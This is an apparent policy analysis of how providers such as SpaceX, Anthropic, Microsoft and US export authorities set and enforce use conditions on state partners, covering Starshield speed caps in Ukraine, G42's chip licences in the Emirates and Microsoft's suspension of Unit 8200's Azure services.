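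Ukraine's army later came to rely on Starshield, a military-grade version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. Under these contracts, SpaceX operates the service and the Pentagon controls it, at least on paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*.

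Several accounts agree that on 14 October 2026 Starshield began dropping the connection to Ukrainian drones flying faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Ten days later Ukraine's defence ministry announced that full speed was back, but an adviser to President Zelensky said the cap was still there. In November Ukrainian units reported the same cap over Russian-occupied territory. The defence ministry recorded no limit over land Ukraine controls, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*. SpaceX called the November reports false and said nothing had changed. Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine* reported that on 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said limits remained, while US secretary of state Marco Rubio said he had checked and the system was working. Consistent reports from drone crews make some kind of cap very likely.

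Nobody has accepted responsibility for it:

- US officials and others told the Wall Street Journal that Musk had ordered the October slowdown, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*.
- Reuters had reported days earlier that the order came from the White House, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ukraine* (2026) recounts.
- Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president decide on any limits, while President Trump denied ordering them.
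- An unnamed American official said that the slowdown had bypassed the Pentagon, and that SpaceX partly restored service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance.

Trump and Musk had criticised Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries shortly before the slowdown. If those strikes were the reason, Ukraine lost service for a reason other than breaking the limit in its terms of use. That would raise w, the chance of losing access without breaking the rules.

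SpaceX's written terms did not keep Starlink off Ukrainian attack drones. This fits the compliance condition, because Ukraine was fighting for survival, the clearest kind of core interest. The speed cap was more effective because it did not need Ukraine's agreement, but it detects only speed. Slower drones could still hit Russian trucks, though more of them were lost on the way, and Ukrainian interceptors became too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered drones. A filter on an AI model can likewise block permitted work while only slowing down forbidden work.

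SpaceX also did not know everything about its customers, despite controlling the network. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre en Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Musk was furious to discover the US military guiding attack drones against Iran through a Starshield plan meant for use on land. SpaceX had asked for $25,000 a month per connection instead of $5,000, arguing that the military was getting a more expensive service than it paid for. So at least part of the dispute was about the price of the forbidden use.

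### Tiered access to the strongest models

In 2026, AI companies used the same kind of control to give different customers different versions of their strongest models. Anthropic's Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards that restricted some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and it was available to fewer customers, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore get something closer to Mythos 5.

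On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models because it was worried about such a bypass. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic called the problem narrow but disabled both models for every customer rather than try to sort users by nationality. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that officials were also concerned that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. If it had, checks on a short list of customers had also failed.

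Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what it called "trusted partners", reportedly more than 100 American companies and agencies. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for its releases. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' details. The June order lasted 18 days. In November a newer version, Mythos 5.2, became available to verified public-sector cyber defence teams in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

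Foreign access is harder to trace. Anthropic announced that it would distribute Mythos to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*. The article does not name any foreign government among them or describe the terms, so it is not evidence that access to Mythos has secured any government's compliance with a restriction.

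Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, predicts that allies will start bargaining over such tiers and that the closest allies will get better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. It compares this to arms exports, except that the provider of a hosted model can keep changing what the customer has, whereas a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered.

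### Why partners fear a shutdown

The power to switch off a service reassures the provider and worries the partner because a shutdown would hurt the partner. Suppose the ministry runs its payroll and border checks on a hosted service, so that a sudden shutdown would cause a one-off loss of 150 on top of the 40 a year it gains from the service. If the provider never cuts off compliant partners, this extra loss raises the ceiling on temptation from 54 to about 74. But if the ministry sees a one-in-three chance each year of losing access without having done anything wrong, its expected loss from disruption is 50 a year. That is more than the 40 it gains, so it would do better to refuse the deal.

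Fear of hidden controls in chips affects how companies design their products. Nvidia left a remote off switch out of Fleet Intelligence to avoid raising that fear. Foster plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and a chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. This would give the United States far more control over chips it has already sold, but it would also give foreign buyers a new reason to buy elsewhere.

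A provider can reduce partners' fear of losing access without giving up the power to withdraw it. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* suggests telling allies in advance what determines their level of access, when the United States can restrict it and what protects them from abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, incident reporting and limits on passing the technology on. A notice period would help with ordinary policy changes, as long as the provider could still suspend a user immediately for a serious breach.

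The provider can also match the form of access to the restriction. If the only condition is that chips stay in the country, the partner can own them and accept location checks and surprise inspections. Enforcing a ban on mass surveillance requires a hosted model with logs and filters, or at least a secured system that can prove its filters are running. A partner ministry could keep payroll and border checks on its own machines and use the hosted model only for work that needs it. A suspension would then hurt the ministry less, but the threat of one would be more credible because it wouldn't stop salaries or close a border.

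## Checking conditions on American AI chips in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has obtained American AI chips on three sets of terms, each giving Washington less control than the last. In 2024 the chips went into a system that Microsoft ran. In late 2025 the Emirati company G42 won permission to buy its own, and since July 2026 it has not needed individual licences. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so limits on the company in practice also limit the state.

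### From Microsoft's cloud to licence-free chips

American worries about G42 centred on China. In 2022 US intelligence agencies learned that G42 had supplied technology that helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The newspaper's sources said the technology had passed through Huawei and included software to optimise the missiles' flight.

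The following year the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess whether the United States could trust Tahnoon with advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that American officials then raised their concerns with the Emirati leadership, and that G42 broke with Huawei afterwards.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between companies, although both governments had a say in it. Chavez (2025) describes its main terms in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a comparison of four Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The companies promised to follow American export law, raise their security standards and prevent diversion.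 G42 would also check its customers' identities to keep out Chinese entities.

The first export licence followed in September. It let Microsoft install advanced chips in G42's buildings, but Microsoft ran the cloud system that used them. The agreement and the licence appear to cover only this Microsoft-run part of G42's operations. G42 could run other AI projects on other technology without being bound by either.

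Plans grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Chavez found that the detailed security conditions were still unsettled that October.

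A month later, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of the company's expected yearly share. Delivery was slow, and only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

By then the United States and the Emirates were fighting Iran together. On 10 July a Commerce Department rule moved the Emirates out of two groups of countries flagged for concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and into a group for close partners. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also let G42, its cloud division Core42, eight American companies and government agencies, including the armed forces, get chips without a licence.

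### Which conditions anyone can check

Most of the known conditions limit access, mainly to keep chips and computing time away from China:

| Condition | Type | What the public can read | Who checks | Known cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep barred personnel out of the Microsoft-run site (2024 licence) | Access | Press accounts | Microsoft and the Commerce Department | Loss of the licence |
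| Exclude Chinese customers and prevent diversion from Microsoft's part of G42's data centres (2024 agreement) | Access | Summaries | A joint Microsoft–G42 committee | Financial penalties, with arbitration in London |
| Meet security and reporting requirements for 35,000 chips (2025 approval) | Access, possibly use | A one-line description | The Commerce Department | Loss of the licence |
| Get permission before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (November 2026 rule) | Access | Full text | Chip exporters, data centre operators and the Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
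| Respect the remaining bans on particular end uses | Use | Full text | Exporters and the Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
| Become a US company by 6 April 2027 or apply again (G42 and Core42) | Wider conduct | Full text, but no definition | The Commerce Department | Loss of licence-free access |
| Make matching investments in American AI infrastructure | Wider conduct | One sentence in a press release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

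The joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter. Microsoft is a poor choice of auditor because it owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services, so a serious breach would hurt its investment. Arbitration in London at least lets Microsoft pursue a claim outside the Emirati courts. But the size of the penalties is secret, and the US government, which has the most reason to care about a leak to China, isn't a party to the contract.

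The licences had given the government more direct control, much of which it gave up with the July rule. Just Security pointed out that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. The licences had also limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, so those limits no longer applied to purchases that didn't need a licence.

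American law did not clearly fill that gap. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier official advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. So for four months G42 could buy chips without a licence, while it was unclear whether American rules stopped it from renting them to a Chinese company.

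The Commerce Department largely closed the gap with a new rule on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs authorisation to provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent. The rule can apply to chips already installed and covers access through an intermediary. Exporters are also expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign.

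The July rule had kept this part of export law in force for approved companies, so the new control appears to bind G42 even when it buys chips without a licence. Rentals below the threshold need no authorisation, however, so a Chinese customer could try to avoid the control by spreading its work across unrelated data centres. The new control may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the department had earlier pushed Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

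### Evidence that G42 keeps its promises

G42's break with Chinese suppliers is the best evidence that the American offer changed its behavior, because the company had been deepening its links with China before the talks. The break also went further than Microsoft's contract required. According to Chavez, G42 voluntarily removed Huawei equipment, sold stakes in Chinese companies, and screened business partners against a US government list of restricted parties.

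The sale of those stakes may have changed less than it seemed. A Democratic staff report from the Senate Banking Committee cites reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, and calls the move an attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. The report comes from political opponents of the administration and relies on press accounts. Still, the sale ended those ties only if G42 gave up control of the holdings. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who owns the new firm and who makes its decisions.

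The 2022 intelligence reports describe conduct from before the agreement, so they are not evidence of a breach. But the current checks could miss similar conduct, because counting every chip in G42's data centres would not reveal whether the company had passed on software and expertise.

G42 has since offered more oversight. In February 2026 it announced plans for a system that would use cryptography to track its chips and verify who was using them. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a shared view of its clusters. American officials could use it to confirm that nobody was accessing the clusters improperly (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg described the arrangement as voluntary.

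Such a system would be far better evidence than a promise if the Americans could check the data behind it, but in late March it was still at an early stage. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The department also acknowledged "progress" on G42's Regulated Technology Environment, its controlled system for American chips. Its statement described that environment as already operational but gave no test results to show whether it was effective.

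In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a July Politico report that career staff at the Commerce Department had warned that the technology could end up in China. The White House reportedly went ahead anyway. Warren did not claim that staff had found diverted chips. She asked the department for its analysis, including any study of the Emirates' history as a transit point for controlled goods bound for China and Iran.

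Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, made a related complaint in a letter, writing that the department had upgraded the Emirates without evidence that it had dealt with the risk of diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked which changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded officials and requested the text of any agreements between the two governments. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, took the opposite view in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) and called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate.

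The administration has not released an audit showing that G42's chips stayed where they should and served only permitted customers, and its critics have not identified a chip that G42 diverted or a Chinese company that used its clusters illegally. The lack of known violations is weak evidence of compliance, because only a first batch of chips had arrived before the rule changed.

Chinese equipment doesn't look like a core interest for the Emirates, since G42 gave it up when the disadvantages of keeping it grew. That is a good reason to think G42 is more likely to keep its chips in the country than the one-in-three starting estimate from military aid. The case for raising the estimate is weaker for computing time, because a Chinese firm can get access through a shell company without any chips crossing a border.

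### Why Washington widened access

The Commerce Department gave its reasons for easing the controls in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), an announcement from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It cited the Emirates' status as a major defence partner and support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also credited the Emirates with a commitment to preventing diversion, but named no new step the country had taken to prevent it.

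The Emirates had helped the United States in the war by carrying out dozens of air strikes on Iran, intercepting hundreds of missiles and keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. After the war began, Emirati officials lobbied the White House for the upgrade and found it more receptive than before. An American official said the fighting had shown that the Emirates was a reliable ally.

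The chip deal probably did not cause this help. Emirati officials at first lobbied against the war, and they joined in after Iranian drones and missiles hit their country, which gave them a strong reason to fight regardless of their chip supply. The United States may have rewarded conduct that would have happened anyway.

Critics suspect another motive. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently founded. The president later reported $263 million in income from the sale. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or the company's executives. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks say he did not answer whether the commerce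 secretary, Howard Lutnick, had.

The timing suggests that the war mattered more than the investment. G42 received few chips for a year and a half after the sale, and the main breakthrough came only once the Emirates was fighting alongside the United States. But the investment came before the May 2025 partnership and the first approvals for G42, so it could have helped earlier. No public evidence shows that it changed a decision, but it makes official assurances about G42 harder to trust because the president's family made money from a deal with the company's chairman.

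The Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the Commerce Department reportedly released the 2025 chips only after pressing the Emirates to deliver on its investment promises.

### What the reward does to the threat

A government that rewards a partner's wartime help with chips can expect difficulty when it later threatens to withhold them over something else. If American officials discovered that G42 had rented computing power to a Chinese military contractor, cutting off G42's chips would also offend the Emirates, which host American forces, invest heavily in the United States and help fight Iran. Emirati leaders know this, so they have reason to expect a quiet warning rather than a cutoff.

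Suppose the Emirates thought before the war that Washington would act on half of the serious breaches it discovered, and now thinks it would act on one in five. Under the compliance condition, the largest temptation the deal can deter would fall by 60%. To restore it, the advantage of American access over the alternatives would have to become two and a half times as large.

The July rule made access more valuable by opening up certain military goods and satellites as well as chips, and by lifting restrictions on American support for Emirati drones. The Emirates now has more to lose if relations collapse. But the larger package encourages compliance only if Washington is prepared to withdraw it, and withdrawing military goods from an ally during a war would be harder than refusing a shipment of chips.

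A better argument for the reward is that a partner whose help has been repaid may expect the United States to keep its promises, and may see its future with Washington rather than Beijing. The alliance could reduce the temptation to help China even as it weakens the threat of punishment. But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that being a good partner against Iran does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure. A contractor can sell access to a Chinese client even when Emirati officials are loyal to Washington.

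The administration could have thanked the Emirates with air defences or trade benefits, and kept chip access tied to audits of the chips. It could also have required membership of the international groups that coordinate export controls. According to Warren, the Emirates is the only country in its new category that belongs to none of these groups, and it has not sought to join.

The Emirates could also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reports that Trump threatened in late November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, and that Democrats, who have criticised the July rule, take control of Congress in January. Earlier in November the Emirates had joined eight other American partners in a pledge to protect sensitive AI technology. Uncertainty about future access gives the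 Emirates less reason to keep that pledge.

### The April deadline

The July rule contains one strong form of pressure. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, so an official who wants to end it can let it lapse without having to persuade anyone to punish an ally. The department can also use renewal to ask for evidence of how G42 has used its chips.

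The deadline is less useful as a test of compliance, because it depends on the companies' nationality. The rule does not define "become U.S. companies", a phrase that appears only in its explanatory text, not in the binding text that sets the expiry date. EnterpriseAM found that American export control lawyers had never seen such language and couldn't tell whether registering in a US state would be enough or G42 would have to sell a majority stake.

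Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly owned by American investors, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. That would bring it more firmly under American law and might make records easier to obtain, but it would not show who had been using the chips. If G42 became American-owned while the same people ran the same data centres, it could satisfy the clause without reducing the risk of diversion.

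A real change in who controls G42 would hurt the Emirates. G42 sells what it calls sovereign AI, promising governments that they can run AI under their own laws. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch. Emirati leaders may also value G42 as proof that a country outside the United States and China can compete in AI. The Emirates could replace Huawei's equipment, but control of G42 may be much closer to a core interest, although the country has not yet had to give up much to keep it.

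The penalty for missing the deadline is also smaller than it first appears. The rule sets no expiry date for Emirati government agencies, which could keep receiving licence-free chips for their own use. G42 would keep the chips it had already bought, so it has a reason to order as many as it can before April. It could then apply for new approval, with support from Microsoft and other influential American investors. The Emirates has also invested in several American AI companies, which gives Washington another reason to avoid a break with the country.

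### What the terms leave out

Even with full compliance, much of what the Emirates does with the chips would be unrestricted. The armed forces can receive them without a licence, and the July rule adds no limit on surveillance of the Emirates' own population. Other parts of export law still forbid certain end uses, but the new status lifted restrictions on supplying goods for missile systems, including drones, with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

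The rule also sets no condition on Emirati conduct in foreign wars. It does not mention Sudan, so an American official who wanted to use chip access to change Emirati policy on the civil war there would have no term to invoke. The unpublished agreements may contain such a condition. If they don't, the Emirates could act against American wishes in Sudan while meeting every known condition, and the provider's compliance record would show no violations.

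The same applies to much of Emirati policy towards China and Russia. Just Security found no visible new concessions on either relationship, and no new security commitments, in return for the July upgrade. It also warned that the United States had given up some of its ability to protect model weights stored in the Gulf, since it now has less information about the data centres and less legal authority over them.

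### How Saudi Arabia compares

Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain, which belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund, has fewer published safeguards than G42. Chavez's study allows a comparison of the four deals as they stood in October 2025:

| Deal | Who would run the computing | Known security agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft, in G42's data centre | A contract with a compliance committee and penalties |
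| Stargate, the first part of the new Emirati campus | American companies, in buildings owned by G42 | A partnership between governments, with details unsettled |
| Amazon and Humain | Amazon runs the cloud and Humain its language models | None announced |
| Nvidia and Humain | Humain | None announced |

The Nvidia deal gave the provider the least control. Humain would operate the chips itself, starting with 18,000, and no separate agreement covered how it used them. Chavez expected export licences to require logs, American inspections and a ban on Chinese technology and staff. Those terms could be strict, but they would depend on a licence that the United States might later drop, as it did for G42.

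G42 and Humain nevertheless got identical chip allowances in November 2025, and they were treated alike until the following July, when G42 got licence-free access and Humain did not. G42 had by then announced its tracking system, so security may have played some part. But when explaining its decision, the department put far more weight on the Emirates' help in the war. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek similar treatment, and both could reasonably conclude that military support will help their case more than a well-guarded data centre.

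## Finding and answering a breach in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft's work for the Israeli military can show how a provider finds a breach and what it does next, which the Gulf deals can't because nobody has publicly identified a breach of their limits on American chips. On 25 September 2025 the company disabled some of the services it sold to Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, citing the Guardian, described this as the first known case of an American technology company halting services to the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

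### How the recordings reached Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts calls and messages. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The article was part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, published in August 2025. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained leaked Microsoft documents. Microsoft disputes much of the account, saying that the meeting concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended for ten minutes and that the company knew nothing about surveillance of civilians.

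The system had reportedly been in use since 2022, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Before that, the unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, and Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Some of them said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

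The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

The surveillance was probably a core interest for Israel, given what it had put into it before the deal. Sariel had pursued it since a wave of stabbings in 2015, and the army had already paid for a large expansion. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to court orders restricting the service, but the project went ahead. A partner can easily keep forbidden work off the provider's machines only if it has enough capacity elsewhere, and the unit wanted extra storage from Microsoft.

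The defence ministry had accepted Microsoft's standard terms, which the company says forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but Microsoft did not publicly declare a breach. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting" and was acting to ensure compliance with its terms. This wording allowed a penalty without a formal finding, as did the American letters saying that Israel "may" have misused cluster munitions.

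The Israeli army said it acted within international law and dealt with companies under legally supervised agreements. It later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's evidence, which included records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

### Why Microsoft did not find it

The first warnings also came from outside. In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military was using Microsoft's AI heavily in the war, and employees protested. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. It based this on an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, including interviews with dozens of employees and an assessment of documents.

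The August investigation prompted a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, which did find evidence. Its investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. Many of those records must have existed in May. But the second review had a precise allegation to work from, which named a unit, a type of data and the service that stored it. A more specific question probably would have helped the first review more than better records.

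Microsoft's promise not to read customers' content was one obstacle. Smith said some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Hospitals and banks need that promise too, so a provider can't simply drop it. But without reading content, a provider may be unable to tell intercepted calls from other large collections of files, even if its usage logs show who stored them and how much space they took.

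The separate system made this harder. Microsoft engineers had helped the unit use Azure from inside its own bases. In its May statement, the company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. If an officer had copied a recording onto a military computer to plan an air strike, Microsoft would have had no record of how it was used there.

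Some Microsoft employees may have known more. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the company's Israeli subsidiary had clearer indications of the project's purpose, because they knew that Unit 8200 had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Some of the engineers were veterans of the unit.

In May 2026 Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that investigators from Microsoft's headquarters had gone to Israel to examine a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. The inquiry also looked at whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties, according to a Guardian report cited by The Decoder. Microsoft declined to comment on the Globes report, so it is still unclear how much local staff knew or withheld.

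Blaming the Israeli office would also be convenient for headquarters. The relationship was described in internal documents as "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure, and in 2023 Microsoft expected it to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. According to the Guardian, the unit had told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. Senior executives may not have known about the phone calls, as Microsoft maintains. But although they had a commercial reason not to ask what a signals intelligence agency wanted to store, they knew enough to ask.

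### What the cut-off achieved

Unit 8200 moved the recordings within days of the August report, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. Ynet cited an estimate that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes before the transfer. Sources named Amazon's cloud as the planned destination, but no public evidence confirms that the data arrived there. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to requests for comment.

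So the storage that Microsoft disabled in September may no longer have held the recordings. The decision still ended the project on Microsoft's servers and prevented the unit from resuming it there. It also withdrew AI services while the unit was reportedly using Azure to transcribe and translate calls. But there is no sign that Israel stopped collecting the calls or deleted those it had, and the surveillance apparently continued elsewhere.

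The penalty was narrow. Smith said Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. A campaign spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the company had disabled "only a small subset of services to only one unit". Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. A narrow penalty is easier for a provider to impose, but the partner also loses less.

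Under the compliance condition, the threat of being cut off deters much less when a rival offers nearly the same service. Suppose a partner that moved to the rival would suffer only a one-off loss equal to a full year's value of the service, or 100. If the chance of being caught and cut off is still 15% and next year still has a weight of 0.9, the threat would deter only a breach worth 13.5 or less, compared with 54 in the original example.

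The cut-off probably did hurt Israel somewhat. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security, and the decision raised doubts in Israel about keeping military data with foreign companies. But Israel already had a contract with two other American companies that reportedly could not cut it off in the same way.

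### What Israel's contract with Google and Amazon allows

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Microsoft bid for it and lost. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 investigation republished by The Wire, describes leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to these documents, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. Suspending service would expose them to legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel can use any service as it likes, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

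| | Microsoft and the defence ministry | Project Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Microsoft's standard terms | Adjusted terms that Israel keeps confidential |
| Suspension after a breach | Microsoft disabled selected services | Forbidden, with financial penalties |
| Location of data | Partly in the Netherlands and Ireland | Mostly in Israel |
| Secret foreign court order for data | No special arrangement reported | The companies must secretly alert Israel |

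The contract is not public, but other documents support parts of this account. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quoted an overview on the Israeli government's procurement website that describes the adjusted terms as "the only terms that shall apply". In 2021, a finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender requirements did not allow the companies to end the service.

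Before Google won the contract, it expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the cloud and no power to restrict what the defence ministry moved there, according to a confidential report obtained by The Intercept (2025). A consultancy hired by Google advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military, but Google later made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, according to a second internal report.

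Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the company. Microsoft reportedly suspected its local managers of withholding information from headquarters, which the Nimbus contract would require some employees to do.

The secret alert could also weaken detection by outsiders. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel, the contract reportedly requires the company to send Israel a small payment, with the amount based on the country's telephone code. A payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States (code 1). Courts are among the few bodies that could force a cloud company to disclose evidence of misuse, and a warning would give Israel time to move or delete any remaining data.

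Google says that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. It called any suggestion that it had evaded its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said that it respects customers' privacy, cannot see their workloads and has no process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry said the companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", refused to disclose them, and denied that it made companies break the law. None of the three directly denied the reported ban on suspending service in these replies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said neither Google nor Amazon had substantively answered its letters about their human rights commitments.

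If the reported terms are accurate, a threat to cut off service under Nimbus has almost no credibility, and better monitoring would do little to deter misuse. The promise of uninterrupted service protects a partner that breaks the rules as well as reassuring one that follows them. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept this term.

The Jerusalem Post instead blamed Israel's defence establishment for negligently storing the disputed data abroad under an ordinary commercial contract, which made it easy for Microsoft to act alone. It saw the Nimbus terms, including arbitration of disputes, as protection against an arbitrary decision by a supplier. A government at war has good reason to want that protection, but arbitration would provide it without a ban on suspension if the arbitrator could confirm a breach and let the supplier suspend service.

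### Where Microsoft's relationship stands now

Microsoft closed its review in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports the same factual findings as in September. It adds that the company gave the defence ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had been consistent with the terms, but it does not describe any reply. The company announced five changes:

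- stronger checks before it signs national security contracts;
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security as projects and political conditions change;
- more guidance for employees on what its policies forbid and when to raise a question;
- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns anonymously.

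Oversight of clearances matters because an employee cleared to hear a customer's secrets may be unable to repeat them to a manager. The reporting channel could also help, but only if employees trust it. Microsoft had fired some of the workers who protested inside its president's office. They were fired for the protest, not for reporting misuse, but the firings may still make colleagues nervous about using the channel. None of the five changes gives Microsoft or an independent auditor a way to check what a military customer has stored.

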